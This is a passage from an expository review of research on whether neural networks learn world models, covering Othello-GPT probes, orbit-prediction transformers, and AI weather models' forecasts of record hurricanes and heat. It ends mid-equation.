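Accurate predictions of orbits don't show that a model has learned Newton's law. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, give the example of Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, which predicted the view from Earth well but implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close as at other times. Kepler later found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which gave excellent predictions of orbits but of nothing else. Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², yields the same ellipses and also accounts for tides and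 falling stones.

Researchers are looking for what they call a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of the system that produced the data. The state of an orbit in Newton's mechanics is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, and the state of a board game is the arrangement of the pieces.

### The Othello board inside a network

The best-known evidence for world models comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, without showing it a board or any rules. The moves were chosen at random from the legal ones, so the network could learn which moves were allowed but not strategy.

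The researchers then trained separate small networks, called probes, to work out the contents of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probes recovered the board, but they were nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, cautions that such a probe might itself compute the board from traces of the moves. That objection applies less to a second experiment, in which the researchers altered the activity so that one disc appeared to have flipped. Othello-GPT then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that a linear probe is enough if it classifies discs as "my colour" and "opponent's colour" instead of black and white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, ran similar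 tests on seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

A network trained on Othello moves represents the board internally and uses that representation to pick legal moves, but might not use it for anything else.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed a way to test for a world model without looking inside the network. They give the network a new task with very little data and examine its predictions for inputs the data doesn't cover, which reveal its inductive bias. If the network has learned a particular world model, it should treat two inputs alike whenever they lead to the same state, whatever the new task is.

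Their simplest case is a walker on a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it where it is. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The inductive bias probe has four steps:

1. Invent a task that depends only on the state, by tossing a coin to label each position 0 or 1.
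2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on 100 sequences with these labels.
3. Record the copy's answers on other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 random labellings, starting from the same trained network each time, and compare the answers for pairs of sequences.

Two numbers summarise the result:

R-IB (respecting state) = the chance of the same answer, given the same state

D-IB (distinguishing state) = 1 - the chance of the same answer, given different states

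Vafa and colleagues rescale R-IB and D-IB so that 1 is perfect. Both measures are needed because a network that always answers 0 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, while a network that answers at random has a high D-IB but an R-IB near zero.

On the five-position line, a transformer's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time, but it scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older design that carries a fixed-size summary from one step to the next, scored 0.78 on R-IB and 0.92 on D-IB. Teoh and colleagues suggest that such differences arise because a transformer can look back at any earlier token, so its training doesn't force it to keep a compact summary of the current state.

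Orbits have continuous states, so two inputs rarely share exactly the same state. The probe therefore uses a reference model, the oracle, which receives the true state and learns the same new tasks. If the oracle gives similar outputs for two inputs, the network should too.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and turned them into about 20 billion tokens. Each sequence lists the positions of the bodies at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate, which ranges from -50 to 50 times the Earth-Sun distance, into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide and gave each bin its own token.

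A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict these sequences with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. A hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved. These are ordinary held-out scores, and only the later tasks lay outside the training data.

The inductive bias probe used 100 small tasks, each a simple linear function of the Newtonian state. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state. Vafa and colleagues then tested Newtonian mechanics more directly by fine-tuning the transformer to output the force on each planet of our solar system, with the true force given for 1% of the observations. The predicted forces were poor. An oracle given the same labels did well by averaging the forces at the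 two most similar labelled states, so the labels were sufficient for a learner with the right description of the state.

They also fine-tuned the transformer on the size of the force in thousands of solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas, to find an equation that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies, and obtained five different equations. The equation for the second galaxy was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five don't contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when they applied it to the oracle's predictions.

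The five equations are too little evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. According to their appendix, each "galaxy" was a random draw of 1,000 points from a single test set, and all five draws used the predictions of the same fine-tuned network. More likely, no simple formula fitted the predictions, so the search returned a different poor fit each time. The experiment does show that the predictions did not follow Newton's law.

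The size of the force is also hard to predict because it depends on the planet's mass, which is almost impossible to infer from its path. A heavier planet feels a proportionally stronger pull and so accelerates at the same rate. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance was left to account for. Their test on our own solar system avoids the problem because they rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the largest had length 1. This cancels the masses and leaves an arrow that points at the Sun and shrinks with the square of the distance, which the transformer also predicted incorrectly.

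A small additional test used three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from an orbit, with numbers attached to ten of them, and had to supply the numbers for the rest. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces. Most of the answers were poor, although Newton's law must appear many thousands of times in the text these models learned from. The test covered only five solar systems and used one prompt, so it is limited evidence about language models in general, but it does show that a model can have read a law and still fail to apply it to unlabelled numbers.

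### Othello boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also tested five network designs on Othello, using 20 million games. They write that each network's top prediction was legal about 90% of the time, but their detailed results range from 99.2% to 99.9%. Yet the transformer scored only 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while the same design with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning the game had not given the transformer any tendency to rely on the state of the board.

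They suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. Two different boards can allow the same next moves, and a network that only has to predict the next move can treat them as one. To check, they split the D-IB into two parts. The transformer scored 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves. A score of 0 would mean that it always gave both boards the same answer, so the merging was far from complete. All five designs showed this tendency to merge boards. When the team fine-tuned a network to draw the whole board, the drawing often had errors but still allowed exactly the right set of moves.

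This doesn't contradict the earlier work on Othello-GPT, which showed that the network represents the board and that this representation affects its choice of move. The inductive bias probe measures what a network relies on when it learns a new task from 100 examples. The probe also covered only 210 openings of ten moves each, chosen so that a network couldn't succeed merely by checking whether two openings contained the same moves.

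The results were different when Vafa and colleagues gave the networks more supervision, training them on three new questions about the board, including whether black or white has more discs. The transformer that had already learned Othello answered this question correctly 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one that started from scratch. The original training therefore helped a lot with a task that depends on the board, even though the transformer's probe scores were no better than those of an untrained one. Across the five designs, though, better probe scores correlated with better results on the new questions, strongly for one question and moderately for the other two.

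### Ellipses instead of forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the orbit network had failed, and found three causes.

One obstacle was the way the coordinates were encoded. They were divided into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. A network starts with a random list of numbers for each token, so it has to learn the order of the bins from the data, including that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa's team had published and looked for a direction in its token representations that corresponded to position. The best fit had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit drawn with these learned positions broke up into four blurred clusters. They argue that a network can't reliably compute the distance r, let alone 1/r², without an accurate representation of position.

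That argument isn't conclusive, because the network predicted positions almost perfectly and so must have represented them in some usable form. Liu and colleagues accept that the map could be stored nonlinearly. In their smaller experiments with sine waves, using fewer bins gave a much better map, and more data also helped. Their fitted formula implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

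The coordinates can also be fed in as plain numbers instead of tokens, but Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well. Each predicted position becomes an input for the next prediction, so small errors grow. In Liu and colleagues' tests, planets generated this way often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. To counter this, they added random errors to the input positions during training, so that the network learned to predict the true next position from slightly wrong ones. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than tokens at every training size they tried.

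Even then, forces did not emerge clearly. For that, Liu and colleagues had to shorten the context, meaning the number of earlier positions the network can see. Newton's mechanics needs only two. If r₀ is the previous position, r₁ the current one and Δt the time between them, the next position is approximately

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ - r₀ + aΔt²

where a is the acceleration, or force divided by mass. The first two terms continue in a straight line, and the last one bends the path towards the sun. Liu and colleagues used units in which a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1, and a time step of 0.2. Suppose such a planet is on a circular orbit, currently at (1, 0) and previously at (0.980, -0.199). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull subtracts 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimals. A network that sees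 only two positions can't predict well without computing something equivalent to that pull.

With 100 positions, the model can instead work out the shape of the ellipse and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues tested both possibilities with linear probes. For the ellipse, they looked for the lengths of its two axes and a vector pointing towards the planet's closest approach to the sun.

| | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
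|---|---|---|
| Force, R² of the best linear probe | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse, R² of the best linear probe | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error of long-range predictions | higher | lower |

Liu and colleagues call the short-context network Newtonian and the long-context network Keplerian. The two differ in degree, since each quantity can be read fairly well from both. The long-context network is more accurate at predicting further ahead, which they attribute to the global fit being less sensitive to noise than a step-by-step calculation.

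Their setting is simpler than the original because every star has the same mass, so the acceleration depends only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the stars ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass. A context of two positions would not have been enough there, because two positions determine the planet's velocity but not the strength of the star's pull. The result is good evidence that a short context makes a transformer compute forces when the force law is fixed, but it does not repair the original network.

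### One orbit, two descriptions

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Liu argues that world models are not unique. People can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations, and a network that continues ellipses has also learned something true about planets.

Around a star of known mass, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it, and vice versa, so the two descriptions contain the same information. Forces are easy to calculate from the first description, and the orbit's size and shape from the second. By choosing force as the new task, Vafa and colleagues tested for Newton's description in particular. A network that fits ellipses might do badly on that task but very well if asked how elongated each orbit is.

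The same ambiguity affects attempts to make transformers form compact summaries. Liu thinks a hard limit on context would be a bad idea in general, because tasks such as generating video need long-term consistency. Teoh and colleagues keep the full context and add a second training goal, which is that a small helper network can predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. They prove that if a network meets both goals perfectly, its internal state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future. But an ellipse and a place on it would satisfy that condition just as well as positions and velocities, so the method does not inherently favour Newton's law.

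### Predicting unfamiliar motion

If both descriptions work on ordinary orbits, the reason to prefer the one based on forces is that it should still work elsewhere. Liu and colleagues expect this but present it as speculation and report no test of it.

Whether they are right probably depends on what changes. More elongated orbits need not cause errors for a model that fits ellipses, because every closed orbit around a single star is an ellipse. The model should fail on a comet that passes the sun once and never returns, since that path is not an ellipse, or in a system where several bodies pull on each other chaotically. Newton's law covers all of these cases, but a network that has learned forces from examples may not. Liu and colleagues' training orbits kept the planet between 0.1 and 3.6 units from the sun. A network can match 1/r² closely over that range and still be wrong at 10 units,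 just as the networks that fitted a parabola between -1 and 1 were wrong outside that range. A heavier star would also be a problem, because the two-position network has no way to tell that the pull has changed, while a long context at least contains the evidence.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) came close to testing Liu and colleagues' conjecture in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained transformers of the same size on the same kind of tokens, using 100,000 orbits and various additions meant to encourage physical behaviour. The pairwise version calculates each body's likely movement from its distance to the other bodies and their relative motion. The temporal version is trained to predict how its internal state for a planet will change as the planet moves. On ordinary orbits the pairwise version was the most accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.063 against 0.140 for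 the temporal version. The temporal version did better on strongly elongated orbits and on much longer forecasts. So the best predictor of familiar orbits was not the best on less familiar ones, as the conjecture requires. But the elongated orbits were still within the range of the training data, so this was a density shift, and Christou and colleagues did not vary the context length.

They did test forces, by fine-tuning each network on 25 labelled forces per orbit and measuring the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. The plain transformer averaged 0.34, so it predicted forces poorly in this experiment too. The temporal version averaged 0.54. When the star's mass was doubled, with no further training, the averages fell to 0.27 and 0.41. These figures come from a single pretraining run of each network. The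 temporal addition reduced the error in position but made angular momentum, which should stay constant along an orbit, drift more.

*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026) tests a real support shift, using charged particles instead of planets. In training, every particle had a positive charge and circled in the same direction. The models were then tested on negative charges, which should circle the other way. A model built so that the charge multiplies the force predicted the reversal in all ten training runs. Two comparison models without that structure predicted it in two runs and one run, worse than chance, because they had learned the direction itself and kept to it. This is clear evidence that a model with the right rule extrapolates where a model that has learned a pattern in the data does not. The researchers built that part of the rule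 into the model, though, so the result doesn't show that a predictor would find the rule by itself.

*Learning How the World Evolves*, from August 2026, reports a more general success with video. Its model learns how a compressed description of the scene changes over time. After training only on red balls moving from left to right, the model correctly predicted the motion of a blue square moving from right to left. The gap between its errors on familiar and unfamiliar scenes was less than a twentieth as large as a standard video model's.

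None of these experiments compares a force-based predictor with an ellipse-fitter on paths that aren't ellipses. Liu and colleagues' two kinds of network would be suitable for this comparison, with comets on open orbits as the test set.

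## Hurricanes stronger than any in the training data

Conventional weather forecasts come from supercomputers that solve the physical equations that govern fluid motion and heat in the atmosphere. Most AI weather models contain none of those equations. Such a model is a neural network that takes the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later. Each output then becomes the next input, so a five-day forecast in 6-hour steps takes 20 passes through the network.

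AI weather models usually learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Stations, balloons and satellites don't measure the whole atmosphere, so ECMWF runs a physics-based model over past decades and repeatedly adjusts it towards the available observations. This gives a complete record of temperature, wind, pressure and other variables at points about 28 km apart. An AI weather model is not given the laws of physics, but it learns from a record that a physics-based model helped to produce.

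Many AI weather models train on data from 1979 to 2015, a period with few of the strongest tropical cyclones (called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific). Sooner or later a storm will be stronger than any in the record. Meteorologists call such an event, physically possible but not yet observed, a grey swan. A model might still forecast such a storm correctly if it had learned from weaker storms how wind, pressure and heat affect each other.

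### Training without strong storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this without waiting for a record storm. They removed strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, so that well-documented hurricanes of Category 5, the top grade on the usual wind-speed scale, were stronger than any it had trained on. FourCastNet predicts 20 atmospheric variables in 6-hour steps and takes much less computing power to train than newer models.

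Sun and colleagues measured a storm's strength by its lowest sea-level air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a tropical pressure below 988 hPa corresponds roughly to a storm of Category 3 or higher, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5. Real storms of these categories have much lower pressures, but ERA5's 28 km grid smooths out their centres. They prepared five training sets and trained FourCastNet five times on each, starting from different random parameters, which gave 25 models.

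| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything from 1979 to 2015 | Fairly good, though on average too weak |
| A random 25% of samples removed, but none with strong tropical storms | About as good as with all the data |
| Every sample with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa removed (also 25%) | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Such samples removed only for the Western Pacific | Pacific storms intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
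| Such samples removed only for the North Atlantic | Atlantic storms intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

Each sample is a snapshot of the whole globe, so deleting one that contains a typhoon also deletes that day's weather over Europe. The models trained with random samples removed control for this loss. They did as well as the models trained on all the data, so the smaller training set can't explain why the models trained without strong storms failed.

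Hurricane Lee, one of the 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023 in the test, is an example of that failure. In September 2023, Lee's winds increased by 85 mph in 24 hours. Sun and colleagues ran each model from 51 slightly different starting states, which gave 255 forecasts for each training set. The models trained on all the data, and those trained with data removed at random, predicted the rapid intensification about a day late, and in nearly all their forecasts the pressure fell below 970 hPa. The models trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken, then slowly recover. Their forecast pressures stayed above 980 hPa, the strength of a moderate Category 3 storm, for all five days.

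Forecasters read a set of forecasts like this, called an ensemble forecast, as a range of possibilities, and a wide spread means the outcome is uncertain. All 255 forecasts showed Lee weakening at first, so they gave no sign of a problem.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When forecasts started a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the models trained without strong storms had some skill for the first day, but then the intensification they predicted slowed sharply. When forecasts started a day after, with the storm already stronger than any tropical storm in training, the models predicted that it would weaken towards the range they had been trained on. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

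Yet the same models were as good as the others at forecasting ordinary weather, both worldwide and in the tropics, and Category 1 and 2 storms. They were also about as good at predicting the tracks of the Category 5 storms, because the large-scale winds that steer hurricanes are not rare. A standard held-out score would therefore not have revealed the problem.

The deletion may have made the test harder than predicting a real grey swan. A training example pairs the state of the atmosphere with the state 6 hours later. If the team dropped a pair whenever either state was below 988 hPa, the remaining examples of storms near that value included only storms that did not fall below it in the next 6 hours. A network that fitted those examples well would learn that storms stop intensifying there. In the full record, many storms pass 988 hPa, and only the very strongest have no examples of further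 intensification. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models trained without strong Pacific storms had the same gap in their Pacific data and still predicted that storms there would fall below 988 hPa.

### What transfers from one storm to another

The training data without strong tropical storms still contained plenty of storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these did not help the models forecast strong tropical ones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to physical differences between the two kinds of storm. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and its strongest winds are close to the centre. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and many have very low pressure but only light winds. The network receives all 20 variables across the whole globe, so its input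 for a deep winter storm near Iceland is very different from its input for a typhoon, even if the central pressure is the same.

Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. The models trained without strong Pacific storms predicted intensification for all 13 Pacific storms in the test, and on 3 of them they matched the models trained on all the data. They did worse on the rest, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from overall. Sun and colleagues found the transfer surprising because the inputs implicitly reveal a storm's location. A network could easily have learned separate rules for the Atlantic and the Pacific.

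An event can break every local record and still resemble events elsewhere in the training data. If a hurricane is the strongest ever to hit a certain coast, but typhoons of similar strength are common in the Pacific data, the model may well forecast it. Sun and colleagues recommend checking the whole globe for physically similar events before calling an event out-of-distribution. Many AI weather models already rescale each variable by its global average and spread, whereas climate scientists usually compare an event with the history of one place.

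### Gradient-wind balance

A natural suspicion is that the models failed because they had not learned the physics of a hurricane. Sun and colleagues checked one important relationship, gradient-wind balance. In a hurricane, pressure rises with distance from the centre, which pushes the air inwards. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, this push roughly balances two outward forces, the centrifugal force on the circling air and the Coriolis force from the Earth's rotation:

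g × dZ/dr = V²/r + fV

V is the speed of the circling wind and r is the distance from the centre. Z is the height at which the pressure has some fixed value, such as 500 hPa, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. Suppose the wind blows at 50 metres per second, 50 km from the centre of a storm at 20° north. The centrifugal term is 50²/50,000 = 0.05, and the Coriolis term is about 0.0025. Dividing their sum by 9.8 gives a slope of about 0.0054, so the 500 hPa surface should rise by 5.4 metres for each kilometre further out. If a forecast has this wind but a much gentler slope, its wind and pressure are inconsistent.

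The Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfied the equation at all distances. FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the centre, and the models trained on all the data did no better than those trained without strong storms. Since the models trained on all the data still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, the violation can't explain why the others failed. Sun and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the failure was the lack of comparably strong storms in training, and that forcing the model to satisfy the equation might not help.

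The successful models predicted that a storm would intensify without getting the physics of its inner region right. They may have learned how strong storms usually develop but little about what causes them to develop that way.

Sun and colleagues also cite evidence that AI weather models learn some dynamics. Hakim and Masanam added small, highly localised disturbances, unlike any pattern in the training data, to the simulated atmosphere, and the models predicted the response. Rackow and others found that AI weather models' short-term forecasts remained relatively accurate in a warmer climate.

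Neither finding contradicts the failure on strong storms. The disturbances had new shapes but were not extreme, so a network could predict their effects from relationships it had learned within the usual range of wind and pressure. A warmer climate consists largely of conditions that already occur somewhere, since a future summer in one country may resemble a present one further south. Predicting a hurricane beyond the training range requires the learned relationships to hold at values the network was never fitted to. The straight-line networks fitted to a parabola had the same difficulty, but they continued at their last slope, whereas FourCastNet's predictions drifted back towards the storms in its training data.

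### Google DeepMind's hurricane forecasts

AI hurricane forecasting has improved greatly since those experiments. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published a paper in Nature on a model called WeatherNext Cyclones. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model's three-day forecasts of a storm's track, strength and size are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company measured this on storms from 2023 and 2024, and the average three-day error was about 100 km in position and 11 knots in wind speed.

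One reason is that the model trained on both nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and IBTrACS, a database of observed tracks and wind speeds for nearly 5,000 past storms. According to the model card, *WeatherNext Cyclones*, the model produces a weather map and a separate set of storm measurements, including maximum wind and central pressure, at each 6-hour step. It can therefore predict a storm's observed strength directly, even though its weather map is too coarse to show the centre properly. Meteorologists had long assumed that good intensity forecasts needed a much finer grid, and Google DeepMind calls it an open question why a 28 km grid works so well.

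Google DeepMind's model has also done well in live use. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. In October 2025, the DeepMind model predicted that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly and hit Jamaica, which helped the center issue an early warning. Some runs of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble also predicted the rapid intensification, but ECMWF reported large uncertainty in the track and strength. In 2026, up to 6 September, the DeepMind model's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than those of the center's official forecasts at five days, while its intensity errors were about the same (Lowry, 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*).

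According to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the model forecast a week in advance that Hurricane Isaias might form. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center cautioned in the same article that an individual model's predictions can change wildly from one run to the next.

These successes probably don't show that the model can handle storms stronger than any in its training data. Melissa came ashore with winds of about 185 mph, among the strongest landfalls on record in the Atlantic, but Hurricane Patricia had reached 215 mph off the Pacific coast of Mexico in 2015, and IBTrACS includes it. Given how well even FourCastNet transferred from one ocean to another, Melissa was very likely a rare case within the training distribution. Google DeepMind does not report how its storms compare with the strongest ones in training, and Lowry's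 figures are season averages, so they can't show how well the model forecast any single storm.

An independent test gave broadly similar results. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared several AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on 178 tropical cyclones that all reached hurricane strength. They turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a smooth probability map and checked how much probability it gave to the storm's actual position. Google DeepMind's FGN, the design behind WeatherNext Cyclones, did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms they could score from 2025. FourCastNet 3, a much newer relative of the model that Sun and colleagues retrained, did better than the physics-based ensemble on 58% of 106 storms from 2021 to 2023.

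The peak winds on FGN's weather maps were still too weak. This is consistent with its good intensity record in live use, because WeatherNext Cyclones predicts maximum wind as a separate quantity. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds, while ECMWF's operational analyses, a more recent source of weather maps, contain stronger ones. Google DeepMind had fine-tuned FGN on those analyses, but its storms remained closer in strength to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the original training data may still be influencing the model, though they warn that the resemblance doesn't prove this.

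They also tested whether stronger winds went with lower pressures, as they should. A rank correlation of -1 would mean that ordering the storms from strongest to weakest wind also ordered them from lowest to highest pressure. FGN scored -0.83, close to the -0.88 in the operational analyses, although its training scores each variable at each location separately. This test is looser than gradient-wind balance, which concerns the shape of a single storm, but it shows that the forecasts combine wind and pressure sensibly even when the predicted storms are too weak. Chalumeau and colleagues conclude that AI models can capture physical relationships that hold well beyond typical weather. That is a fair reading, but weather far from typical can still be in the training data.

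### Why storms come out too weak

Besides missing data, the way AI models are trained can make them underestimate the intensity of hurricanes. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compares versions of the centre's AI model, the AIFS. Developers often finish training by having a model forecast several steps in a row and penalising the errors along the way. This improved the AIFS's track forecasts but made its predicted storms far too weak. A version with the same extra fine-tuning but without the multi-step forecasts kept most of the improvement in tracks, and its intensity forecasts were comparable to those of ECMWF's physics-based model, or better beyond 36 hours.

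The likely reason is uncertainty about the storm's position. If the storm could be in any of several places, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible maps, and averaging turns one deep low into a wide, shallow one. Training a model to minimise squared error can therefore weaken the storms it forecasts, even if the training data contains many strong ones.

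Faults like this are fairly easy to correct afterwards. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, added a second learned model that reads an AIFS forecast and predicts how much to adjust the storm's wind and pressure. Claude Fable 5, a language model, designed and built the whole system in a few hours under one scientist's direction. The corrected forecasts are competitive with the best operational forecasts from 12 hours to seven days ahead. The test used storms from 2025 that were not in the training data (ECMWF, *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*). According to Lowry, the correction reduced intensity error by a factor of three.

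But the correction is also trained on past storms. It can learn that the AIFS makes a Category 4 storm look like a Category 2 storm, because the record contains many such errors. For a storm stronger than any in the record, the correction has no errors to learn from, so it has to extrapolate too.

### Remedies for storms that never occurred

Sun and colleagues point out that giving rare cases more weight in training, as one would for a density shift, can't help with grey swans, because the training data contain none. The alternative is to add artificial storms to the data.

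Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, describe a way to simulate such hurricanes. They start from a real storm and use a weather model that lets a computer calculate how small changes in the starting state affect the outcome. They then adjust the starting state repeatedly to bring the storm closer to the one they want. They turned Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm that turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Similar changes worked for four other hurricanes. Hakim and Agrawal suggest training data as one use for these storms, but the altered Fiona ended as an extratropical cyclone, and FourCastNet learned little about tropical storms from cyclones of that kind.

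Sun and colleagues think physics-based simulations are a more promising source than generative AI. An ordinary simulation spends most of its time on ordinary weather, so researchers use rare-event sampling, in which they run many copies of a climate model, stop those heading for nothing unusual and make slightly altered copies of the rest. A fast AI model can help predict which copies to keep. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines an AI emulator with a climate model called PlaSim in this way. The storms come from the physics-based model, so a poor prediction by the AI wastes computing time but does not produce an unphysical storm.

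Developers can also train on simulations from the start. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) presents HiRO-ACEv2, which imitates a global physics-based model with a 3 km grid and needs less than a three-hundredth of the computation. It generates rain, wind and pressure for large numbers of storms, and its developers changed the training to match the frequency of extremes in the simulation. Researchers could simulate thousands of years with such emulators and count the rare storms. Sun and colleagues warn that the count may be unreliable for storms stronger than any in training. If an emulator behaves like the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms, a 10,000-year run will contain many storms near the maximum in its training data and hardly any above it.

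Nobody has tested whether any of this would have prevented FourCastNet's failure. Sun and colleagues note that artificial storms would have to fit into realistic global weather maps, or they could cause unphysical forecasts elsewhere. Nobody appears to have repeated the full removal test on a newer global model such as FGN either. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to fail in the same way because they learn in essentially the same way, but this prediction is based on one fairly old design. WeatherNext 2-mini, a compact 111 km-grid version of Google DeepMind's model, might take little enough compute to retrain for the test.

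The closest thing to a repeat is a study of rainfall. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) presents StormGen, a generative model trained on ten years of hourly rain maps of southeast Texas. Given the first hours of a storm, it produces many possible versions of the rest. The team withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and used the model to generate 32 continuations of each. For a typical withheld storm, about 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. This share did not fall systematically for the more severe storms. From a single hour of Harvey's rain, the model generated continuations that lasted between 32 and 96 hours, compared with 71 hours in the reference record.

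This is a better result than FourCastNet's, but StormGen had an easier task. The researchers instructed it to produce an extreme storm, using a general description based on the training data, while FourCastNet had to predict without such an instruction that a storm would become extreme. They also withheld storms with particular combinations of duration and intensity, so the training data could still include long storms with moderate rain and short ones with very heavy rain. StormGen may have combined a duration and an intensity that it had trained on separately, without having to produce rain heavier than any in its training data.

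## Record-breaking heat and how forecasts of it are scored

Few hurricanes reach Category 5, so tests on the strongest storms rely on small samples. Local temperature records are broken far more often, so researchers can score hundreds of thousands of forecasts of them. Two teams did so in 2026. In April, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that AI models did worse than a physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind. In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reported the reverse for heat in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. The two teams tested different AI models, but much of the disagreement comes from how they scored the forecasts.

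### HRES and three AI models

Zhang and colleagues compared GraphCast (from Google DeepMind), Pangu-Weather (from Huawei) and FuXi (from Fudan University) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four are deterministic, meaning each gives a single forecast with no probabilities.

The team found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each of the 12 calendar months between 1979 and 2017, in every land square on the ERA5 grid outside Antarctica. Any value in the test years, 2018 and 2020, that went beyond these limits counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are not independent, because a single heatwave can break records in many neighbouring squares for days.

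Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three AI models forecast wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time. The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days.

The AI models' forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and they predicted too few records overall. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. In a plot Zhang and colleagues presented in May, the error scale for two-day forecasts of heat records runs from 2°C to 5°C. The team describes the pattern as a soft cap around the most extreme value in the training data. They think AI models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, whereas physical equations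 have no such limit. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), team member Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### The conditional mean and selection by outcome

Wessel and colleagues object that the comparison was not like for like. The squared-error training that weakens forecast hurricanes pushes most deterministic AI models towards the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes that are possible given what is known. Suppose that, given today's weather, there is an 80% chance of 34°C in three days and a 20% chance of 41°C. The expected squared error of a forecast f is

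0.8 × (f - 34)² + 0.2 × (f - 41)²
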